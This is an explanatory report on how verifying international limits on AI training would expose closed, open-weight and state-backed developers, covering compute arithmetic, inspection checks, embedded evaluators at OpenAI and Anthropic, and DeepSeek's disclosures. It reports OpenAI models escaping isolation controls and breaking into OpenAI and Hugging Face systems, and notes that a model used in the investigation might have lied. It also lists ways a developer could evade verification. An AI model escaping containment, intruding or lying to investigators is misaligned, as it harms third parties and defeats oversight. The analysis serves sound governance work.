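# How verification exposure differs across closed, open-weight and state-backed AI developers

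## What inspectors check and what AI developers keep secret

Verification means checking that a party follows agreed rules without relying on its word alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies the use of nuclear material by tracking declared stocks between facilities and sending inspectors to the sites. States have no comparable arrangement for artificial intelligence. If governments ever agreed to limit advanced AI, inspectors would need access to the companies and institutes that build it, and these developers guard very different things. One sells access to a model that outsiders may not copy, another has already released its model for anyone to download, a third rents its machines to outside customers, and a fourth works for a defence ministry. The same inspection rule may therefore burden some of them more than others.

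Foreign inspection of AI developers is still hypothetical. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes a way to enforce or verify anything, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. President Trump has since declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Within the United States, six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but an auditor whom a company picks and pays is very different from a foreign inspector. *US-China Verification of Frontier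 AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out three approaches to verification that the two countries could combine, but notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Training, weights and computing power

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers called weights. During training, a program processes a large amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so the owner may never notice.

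Training an AI model takes data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and computing hardware. The hardware consists of specialised chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A chip of the generation that companies bought in 2023 and 2024 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand such chips need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, and a hundred thousand need about three days. The total in both cases is roughly 7 million chip-hours.

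Most proposals for checking AI start from the chips, because the other inputs are hard to track. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and their total capacity is finite. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months over a decade, so a serious developer needs a large and visible stock of chips. However, the size of a training run is only a stand-in for what the resulting model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls it "sometimes a proxy for risk".

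### The four checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the clearest account of what inspectors would have to establish. It draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and adapts a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. It had not yet been formally peer reviewed. The paper uses "Prover" for the party that must show its compliance and "Verifier" for the party that checks it. The Prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory.

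Verification begins with the Prover declaring which large groups of chips it owns and what it used them for. It can then cheat in four ways, each addressed by a separate check: it can lie about a declared job, openly declare a forbidden job and hope nobody notices, run a secret job on known machines, or run one on hidden machines.

Inspectors check whether a developer trained a declared model as it claimed, on the listed data and with the stated amount of computing. They pick a stretch of the training run at random and repeat it on machines that both sides trust, a method known as partial re-execution. If the repeated stretch does not lead to the weights that the developer saved at the time, the declaration is false.

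Inspectors check that the declared training data and models have the required properties, because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. For example, an agreement might ban certain biological sequences from training data, and a developer might openly list them. Or it might require that a model score below a set threshold on a test of weapons knowledge. Scher and Thiergart note that this is difficult in practice because the Verifier needs to know that it is testing the right model, each side needs to protect its secrets during the test, and the science of testing models is immature.

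Inspectors check whether confirmed jobs account for the computing capacity of known data centres. A site with 10,000 of the chips described above has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the Verifier has confirmed jobs that used 20 million of them, 1.6 million remain unexplained. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 7 million, so no such run can have been hidden there. But five sites with the same remainder have 8 million unexplained hours between them, and developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, in which a device records a hash, a short code that changes whenever the underlying data changes, for all traffic in and out of a data centre. The Prover later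 has to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The hash does not disclose the traffic itself, but the device sits where all of it passes.

Verifying **that no hidden sites exist** is the hardest of the four, because a Prover can show an inspector a building but cannot show that there is no other. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret sites, because few firms make advanced chips. If a manufacturer's books show 50,000 chips shipped to a country and inspectors find 46,000 in declared buildings, somebody has to explain the other 4,000.

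A violator needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues conclude that an inspection regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. Some checks hurt certain developers more than others, and excusing a developer from the one that hurts it most would lighten its burden but also show would-be violators how to avoid detection.

The test rule for comparing developers is that each must declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP and accept all four checks. The rule is only for comparison, and no government has proposed it to another. Its threshold matches one in the European Union's AI Act, but that law attaches different duties to it. Because the rule is the same for every developer, any difference in burden between two developers comes from the developers themselves.

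Baker and colleagues reserve the term "large-scale" for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. On the arithmetic above, 5,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days, so the test rule would start to apply near the lower end of their range. Leading developers, which were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, would exceed the threshold many times over, and the rule would also cover a fair number of smaller developers.

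### What the checks can touch

The rule covers only training, but a Verifier cannot exclude a secret training run without knowing what else the chips were doing. The declarations that Baker and colleagues describe would contain weights, training code, training data, usage data, intermediate results and figures on how heavily the hardware was used.

| Secret | How a check can reach it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Repeating part of a run, or testing the finished model, puts a copy on some machine that the developer does not fully control |
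| Training methods | Repeating a run requires the code and settings, and staff may have to answer questions about them |
| Data | The Verifier needs the data to repeat a run, and may need to search it for forbidden material |
| Chip numbers and origin | Counting chips and tracing each one to its seller is the substance of the search for hidden sites |
| Customers' data | Hours that customers bought also need explaining |
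| Future plans | Empty halls, power connections and chip orders point to the size of the next run |
| Military uses | A list of sites and jobs can disclose where a military computes, how much, and for what |

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of *use*, which contain a laboratory's weights and algorithms, more sensitive than declarations of *ownership*. Weights and algorithms are a laboratory's core property, whereas they think a rival gains little from knowing where a data centre stands. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The UN Scientific Advisory Board instead sees the sharpest conflict over almost the same information that Baker and colleagues consider less sensitive, "basic information like location or compute capacities" that might reveal something strategic.

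The two rankings fit different Provers. A company that earns its money by selling access to a model mainly wants to protect its weights, since its buildings already appear in planning applications, whereas an army wants to keep its buildings secret. A developer that bought its chips through a dubious middleman may worry more about revealing their serial numbers than about losing technical secrets. No single order of sensitivity holds for all of them, which is a reason to doubt that one rule would burden them equally.

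Training methods leak differently from model weights. Weights are large files, so a guard can watch the cables they would have to leave through. A method may be one trick that a researcher can explain in a minute, so an inspector may learn it without carrying anything out of the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure.

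How much secret information an inspection exposes depends heavily on the tools used. Baker and colleagues want the Prover to report through technology that protects confidentiality. One option is Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent chips. Both sides read and approve a test program in advance, then the chip runs it on encrypted inputs and outputs little beyond the result. Another option is a small group of machines that both sides have physically secured, which can take in a great deal of information but release only a verdict. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" leaves hardly any room to smuggle out a model.

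These tools are not ready for use in inspections. Baker and colleagues give reasons to expect that attackers can break current versions of Confidential Computing, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand attacks from every state. The Board also collected expert estimates of what it would take to develop purpose-built verification hardware, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to it being impossible.

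In the meantime, verification has to rely on people. Scher and Thiergart observe that more access, such as letting inspectors walk through data centres, can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the rating "Relatively Invasive" even to a video tour in which an auditor directs the camera around a data centre to confirm that the chips are there. So the test rule would expose developers more if states adopted it now than if they first spent some years developing the tools.

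### Measuring exposure

Verification exposure is what a developer stands to lose when someone checks it. It has two parts, the secrets that may leak and the direct cost of complying:

**exposure = Σ (pᵢ × Lᵢ) + C**

For each secret *i*, pᵢ is the chance that checking leaks it and Lᵢ is the loss if it leaks. The sum runs over all the developer's secrets. C is the compliance cost, which consists of staff time, equipment, machines idle during an inspection, and delay.

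In an invented example, a developer's weights are worth $20 billion to it and inspection adds a 0.1 per cent chance of losing them, so the expected loss is $20 million. Its training methods are worth $3 billion, but an inspector could memorise them, so the chance is 2 per cent and the expected loss is $60 million. Leaked customer data would cost it $500 million, and a 1 per cent chance of a leak adds $5 million. Compliance costs of $15 million bring the total to $100 million, of which the weights, the most valuable secret, account for a fifth.

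If the same developer publishes its weights, the first term drops to zero because anyone can already download them, and exposure falls to $80 million. The other terms and the compliance cost stay the same. Even developers with nothing to hide pay the compliance cost, and for a small developer it may be the larger part of the total cost of verification.

Nobody has measured real values for these quantities, and the formula is mainly useful for keeping different kinds of loss separate. It is also an imperfect description. Leaks may happen together, as when one break-in exposes both weights and customer files. The loss depends on who obtains the secret, for example a foreign regulator or a direct competitor. Some Provers will not decide by expected value at all, such as a government that refuses even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak because it thinks the leak could bring it down.

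### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control scholars call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off. The Verifier needs information to confirm compliance, but the same information can make the Prover less safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) treats this trade-off as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. It identifies three factors that ease or worsen the trade-off, all of which appear in the formula.

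The sensitivity of a secret determines how much harm its exposure would do. Saddam Hussein reportedly kept obstructing United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that inspections would disclose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against him. The specificity of a check determines how many secrets it exposes. A check that showed only compliance would pose no trade-off between verification and secrecy. Real checks tend to gather more than they need, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol. Effective inspectors would have collected information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets.

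The last factor is what the other side can find out without an inspection. If spies and satellites have already obtained everything that an inspection might give away, the Prover loses no further secrecy by being inspected. In the formula, this lowers p, the chance that the *checking* causes the leak, just as publication does. Exposure therefore depends partly on the rival. Inspecting the same data centre reveals more to a state with poor intelligence than to one that has spied on it successfully for years.

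Harack and colleagues acknowledge in a note that corporations and individuals face a similar trade-off, which their report does not fully explore. They reason that mechanisms good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies could probably protect commercial information in most cases too. They may well be right that such protection can work, but this leaves open who pays for it and what happens before the mechanisms exist. They estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort, so a company inspected before then might have to do without that protection.

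### Kinds of developer, and why they overlap

Five labels cover the developers that an agreement would have to reach.

- A **closed developer** sells access to a model and keeps the weights secret.
- An **open-weight developer** publishes the weights, usually without the training data or the full training code.
- A **fully open project** publishes all three.
- A **hyperscaler** runs very large data centres and rents computing to others; some hyperscalers also train models of their own.
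- A **state-backed developer** belongs to a government, or takes its money or its direction. The label stretches from public universities to military programmes.

The labels overlap too much for each to have a single level of exposure. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models secret, publishes those of its Gemma models, and rents out computing through Google Cloud. Meta became known in the field for releasing the weights of its Llama models, but it also has models whose weights it keeps secret. A state-backed developer can fit any of the other labels too, because state backing does not determine what a developer publishes.

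Exposure therefore depends more on the activity than on the company. If Google trained an open-weight model above the threshold, the test rule would put no secret weights at risk, because Google was going to release them. The same rule would cover some of Google's most valuable files if it applied to a Gemini training run. If it applied to the cloud business, it would cover the secrets of other people, who may never have agreed to inspection.

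However, a company can train a secret model, train a public one and serve its customers on chips in the same building. An inspector accounting for the hours those chips run then has to cover all three activities. A developer could reduce this overlap by moving its open work to separate sites, at some expense, but a firm with only one data centre does not have that choice.

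## OpenAI and Anthropic under outside examination

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to their leading models but keep the weights secret. No treaty inspector has examined either company. Both have let in outside researchers they chose, and the terms of that access give some idea of what a closed developer will show and what it withholds even from people it trusts.

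### The investigation after the Hugging Face incident

According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal security tests in July 2026 and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an outside analysis, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

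METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on work at OpenAI by three people, two from METR and one from Redwood. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice because the records had gaps, for a total of six days. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and raw reasoning of one AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let it use about $400,000 worth of model access for the analysis free of charge.

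OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although related activity began earlier and continued later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. METR's researchers could not query the internal model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. METR's researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each dataset.

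OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures about the size of the transcripts and part of a name that one agent had given itself. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

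Even small details, such as the length of a transcript or a page of raw reasoning, can be worth treating as trade secrets because they may hint at how a company trained its model, and competitors could read the published report.

One part of the investigation resembled treaty verification. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An inspector looking for undeclared training would also test one set of records against another. But both sets here came from OpenAI. The team saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they mostly had to trust that it had not.

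### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord, which also calls for outside assessment. Evaluators had asked for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

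By December, Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, meaning the design of their neural networks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without disclosing what they cover.

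Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, where an assessment needs them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

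On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, staff from these organisations can see source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

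OpenAI's conditions are tighter than Anthropic's. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

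Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The terms support his argument, since Apollo can examine only agreed claims about particular models and periods. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

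Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Both companies ended up with less control than they wanted. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. A treaty inspector would also need information that companies want to protect.

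### The four checks at a closed laboratory

None of these arrangements comes close to the test rule. The embedded evaluators mostly study how models behave and whether the company's safeguards would detect misbehaviour. This work overlaps with the check on a model's properties. The published terms do not include repeating part of a training run, accounting for a data centre's hours or looking for hidden chips.

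Checking that a model **was made as claimed** would expose the most. To repeat a stretch of training, the Verifier's machines need the weights from the beginning and end of that stretch, the data in the order the model received it, the code, and settings such as how strongly each batch of data changes the weights. Together, these are most of the training recipe. A competitor that obtained them would have the model and a good start on making the next one.

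Checking that a model has the required properties can be less intrusive. A verifier can test the model by sending it questions while the weights stay on the developer's machines, although someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a copy, which is known as distillation. Checking compliance with rules about training data is more intrusive, because a person or program has to search the data.

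An inspector who accounts for the computing hours of known data centres also has to account for the many small experiments that a closed laboratory runs. These experiments may be the most sensitive information, since they show what the laboratory is trying next and which ideas have already failed. The inspector only needs to know that none of them was a large training run in disguise, but the laboratory still has to prove it.

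The search for hidden data centres exposes a closed laboratory less than other checks do, at least if its main sites are already public knowledge. It could still reveal the laboratory's methods indirectly. Baker and colleagues list staff interviews as one way to uncover violations, and an engineer who knows where the chips are may also know how the company trains its models.

Weights and training methods account for most of the loss because the business depends on both. Whoever steals the weights can offer the same service without paying for the research or the training, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Stolen weights lose value once the developer releases a better model, but a good training method keeps its value longer because it can be used to train the next model too.

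Anthropic gives METR's staff broad access to internal systems but withholds the architecture, which suggests that methods are harder to protect from a visitor than weights are. Methods also made up more of the total than weights in the hypothetical example of a developer with $100 million of exposure.

### How a check could keep the secrets in

In principle, an inspection could confirm a training run without anyone on the Verifier's side seeing the weights or the code. The developer would first commit to a record of the run. For example, it might save the weights 1,000 times during a run of 10^25 FLOP. At each save, it would calculate a hash of the saved weights, the code and the data used since the last save, and send only the hash to the Verifier. The hashes would prove only that the record hasn't changed since the developer made it, so a developer could still commit to a record of a training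 run it had invented.

The Verifier therefore needs evidence of what the chips were doing. Devices on the network cables can record data passing between machines, and power meters can show how heavily the machines were used. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the recorded traffic inside the data centre and giving the Verifier only signed hashes of it. The developer would have to store the traffic, or be able to reproduce it, in case the Verifier asks about it later. The recording devices would be very simple and impossible to reprogram, so that neither side could easily repurpose them.

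After receiving the hashes, the Verifier picks some stretches of the run at random, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones it will have to defend. If 50 of the 1,000 stretches are false, a sample of 60 misses all of them only about 4 per cent of the time, but if just one is false, it is missed 94 per cent of the time. Random sampling is therefore good at finding a run that is false throughout but poor at finding one small forbidden addition. The draft argues that sampling can still deter a government that wants to keep its cheating secret, because such a government has to avoid detection every time.

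The next step is partial re-execution, in which the developer loads the chosen stretches into a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides have secured. The cluster repeats those stretches and compares the results with the saved weights. Sixty of 1,000 stretches are 6 per cent of the run, or 420,000 of its 7 million chip-hours. Repeating them would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips about two and a half weeks.

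Finally, the cluster reports "pass" or "fail", and the two sides wipe its memory. A single verdict reveals very little, but several together can reveal much more if the Verifier can choose the questions freely. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million, perhaps the exact value of a secret training setting. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the tests beforehand and limit their number.

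A "fail" may mean that the developer cheated, that a chip malfunctioned or that the checking software made a mistake. Under the draft's proposal, the parties would agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing more and more information until they know the cause. An innocent developer could therefore lose some of its secrecy because of a technical fault. If inspectors ran 10,000 checks a year and one in a thousand failed by accident, ten disputes a year would go through this procedure.

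Much of this system does not exist yet.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Hashes | In everyday use for other purposes |
| Partial re-execution | A research technique, also called proof-of-learning; telling honest code and data from material built to fool it is unsolved |
| Devices that record network traffic | Designs on paper; suitable parts may already exist |
| Power meters and other sensors | Meters exist, but nobody can yet estimate reliably how much power a declared job should use |
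| Trusted clusters | Still to be built |

The table mostly follows the list of open problems that Baker and colleagues drew up in 2025. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem, but they expect cheats to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start sooner.

There is also disagreement about whether two hostile states would ever both accept the chips in a trusted cluster, as such a cluster requires. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that they never will, because nobody can show that an advanced chip from another country is free of hidden functions. It proposes letting untrusted chips do the heavy computing while each side uses its own simple devices to check the results and control what leaves the room. The two sides then do not have to agree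 on a chip, but guards and inspectors have to make sure that nobody tampers with the wiring.

If the methods worked, they would shift a closed laboratory's exposure from leaks towards routine compliance costs. In the invented example, if they cut the chance of losing the weights from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the training methods from 2 to 0.1 per cent, and the customer data from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss from leaks would fall from $85 million to $5.5 million. If the extra equipment doubled compliance costs to $30 million, total exposure would be $35.5 million.

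### Whether closed laboratories are the most exposed

Among commercial developers, closed laboratories probably have the most to lose from a single leak, because their income depends on keeping both their weights and their methods secret. However, a large closed laboratory can limit leaks and bear the cost of compliance more easily than a smaller developer can.

One advantage OpenAI and Anthropic have is practice with outside examination. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information early in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that, in a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version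 and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. These companies have already worked out which documents an outside reviewer may read, who approves redactions and what happens when the reviewer objects. A developer facing its first inspection would have to work this out under pressure.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have money and people. The Hugging Face investigation took nine researchers and $400,000 of computing. That is a small amount for a company that reportedly considered spending $5 billion on one of its evaluators. A developer with twenty researchers would have to pull almost half of them away from their work.

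The claim that closed laboratories are the most exposed looks right if exposure is measured in dollars, but doubtful if it is measured as a share of what the developer can afford. A closed laboratory with an expected loss of $100 million may cope better than a small company with an expected loss of $5 million.

Closed laboratories have let people test their models and read their internal reports, but they have much less practice in proving how they trained a model, and apparently none in accounting to an outsider for all their chips. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and the test rule begins with a declaration of that information. The declaration could stay confidential between the parties, but the Verifier would still learn it.

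### From a chosen evaluator to a rival's inspector

METR's access is weak evidence of how a closed laboratory would fare with an inspector from a rival state. METR's embedded team has signed binding agreements with Anthropic, and METR says its work depends on good relations with the companies. If it leaked a secret, laboratories would probably not invite it back. An inspector from a rival state might be rewarded for the same leak, so a leak would be both more likely and more damaging. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* addresses this case and assumes that the Verifier is a hostile government working with its own companies to steal weights, code and data.

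Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR because METR might also work for a competitor. It would have a much stronger reason to withhold it from an inspector whose own country has competing laboratories. But the Verifier's machines need the architecture, among other things, to repeat part of the training. Without sealed machines that both sides accept, Anthropic would have to show a rival information it does not routinely show METR.

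The inspector would also have less reason to believe what the company provides. OpenAI picked the first transcripts that METR's team received by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it did not supply a broader set until the third visit. The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, to get through so much material. METR says it cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis. A rival state would be unlikely to accept evidence on these terms and would want more than METR received, but the company would have more reason to refuse.

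Even a friendly examiner adds some security risk. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An international inspectorate that held records from several laboratories would be a more attractive target.

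Some of this experience would still be useful to an inspectorate. The Hugging Face investigation showed that two days was too short and that the first set of records was incomplete. Anthropic's arrangement offers a way to dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material, and an inspectorate could copy its practice of keeping the embedded team's work from other colleagues.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners usually answer to the government of the country where they work. A treaty could likewise use domestic examiners and share only their verdicts with the foreign government, so the laboratory would not have to admit foreign inspectors. But the foreign government would then have to trust the domestic one, which may want its own laboratories to win.

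## DeepSeek and what publishing a model leaves hidden

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can download, run and change them. OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights. A leak of weights it has already published would not harm DeepSeek, so in that respect it has less to fear from inspectors than a closed laboratory does. But DeepSeek withholds most of what an inspector would need to confirm how it made the weights, and a Chinese company may have stronger reasons than an American one to keep some of that information private.

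### What DeepSeek discloses

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes their design in great detail. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 49 billion parameters for any one token. The report gives the number of layers, the size of the training batches and how strongly each batch changed the weights. DeepSeek also acknowledges in the report that training repeatedly became unstable, and that it found two effective remedies but does not fully understand why they worked.

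DeepSeek has published some of its code too. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a company paper on its previous generation of models, names DeepGEMM, which multiplies large tables of numbers, and DeepEP, which moves data between chips. Both are important parts of a training system, but not the complete program that trained the model.

DeepSeek is much vaguer about its training data. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which the company describes as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other high-quality material. The company says it filtered out mass-produced web pages and favoured scientific papers and technical reports. Nobody could rebuild the dataset from this description, or tell whether it contains a particular book, a banned biological sequence or output from another company's model.

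Publishing a model reveals little about the failed and preliminary runs behind it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that DeepSeek tries each new technique on small models first. For example, it tested a lower-precision number format on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3. DeepSeek has not published the total chip time used for such experiments.

DeepSeek has not published how many chips it has in total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes a network with room for 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Those figures cover one cluster, and the company may have others.

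### Checking a training claim with arithmetic

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, became famous for how little it seemed to cost. DeepSeek reported that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. Only DeepSeek's own report supports the number of hours, but outsiders can test whether it is consistent with the size of the model.

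Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, two to produce the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the operations required were about:

**6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

An H800 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format. In the reported time, the chips could therefore have performed:

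**2.788 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP**

DeepSeek's claim implies that the chips did about 33 per cent of the work they could theoretically have done. This is plausible, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for other chips.

A comparison with Meta supports it. Willison, in *deepseek v3*, notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on 15 trillion tokens, about 11 times as many hours as V3. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so by the same formula it needed about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, also 11 times as much as V3. Meta's H100 chips have the same peak 16-bit speed as DeepSeek's chips, and their utilisation also works out at 33 per cent. DeepSeek therefore saved hours mainly by using a small part of the model at a time, and did not need to get more out of each chip than Meta did.

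Some of DeepSeek's other figures are consistent with this. It attributed 2.664 million of the hours to the main stage of training and the rest to later stages. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. The same paper puts utilisation at 39 per cent. This is higher than the rough formula gives because it includes work that the factor of six leaves out, mainly the comparisons a model makes between tokens. With that work included, V3 took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

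This shows only that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. If the company had used 20 trillion tokens and 3.77 million hours, and had reduced both figures in proportion, the calculated utilisation would still be 33 per cent. The calculation is more likely to expose a false figure that was not adjusted to match the others. A claim of one million hours, for example, would have implied 92 per cent utilisation, far above what developers achieve in practice. Even that would not strictly rule the claim out, because V3 did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is about twice as high.

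The calculation also covers only the run that DeepSeek chose to report. Heise's *DeepSeek* notes that the company itself said the cost excluded earlier research and experiments. The analysts Heise cites estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation. If they were right, the V3 run used about 4 per cent of them for less than two months, and the published figures do not cover the rest.

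### How close V4 comes to the threshold

V4-Pro allows only half of the same test. Its parameters and tokens give 6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3 per cent below the threshold of the test rule. A fuller count raised V3's total by about 12 per cent. A similar increase would put V4-Pro at nearly 1.1 × 10^25, so the rule would apply. The increase may not be the same, because the two models handle comparisons between tokens differently. DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro further by building more than ten specialist models and then teaching their skills to a single model.

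Whether the model is subject to inspection therefore depends on which operations count and whether the specialists belong to the same run. A developer near the threshold would prefer the counting method that avoids inspection. The smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Together the two models exceed the threshold even on the rough formula, but the test rule applies to each run separately.

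The other half of the test needs chip-hours. DeepSeek's account of how it trained V4 gives neither the hours nor the number of chips, which is less than it disclosed for V3. At V3's pace, V4-Pro would have taken about 7.9 million H800 hours, or 160 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek may have trained the model for that long, or it may have used more chips or newer ones.

### The four checks at DeepSeek

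For the comparison with other developers, suppose that V4-Pro does fall under the test rule.

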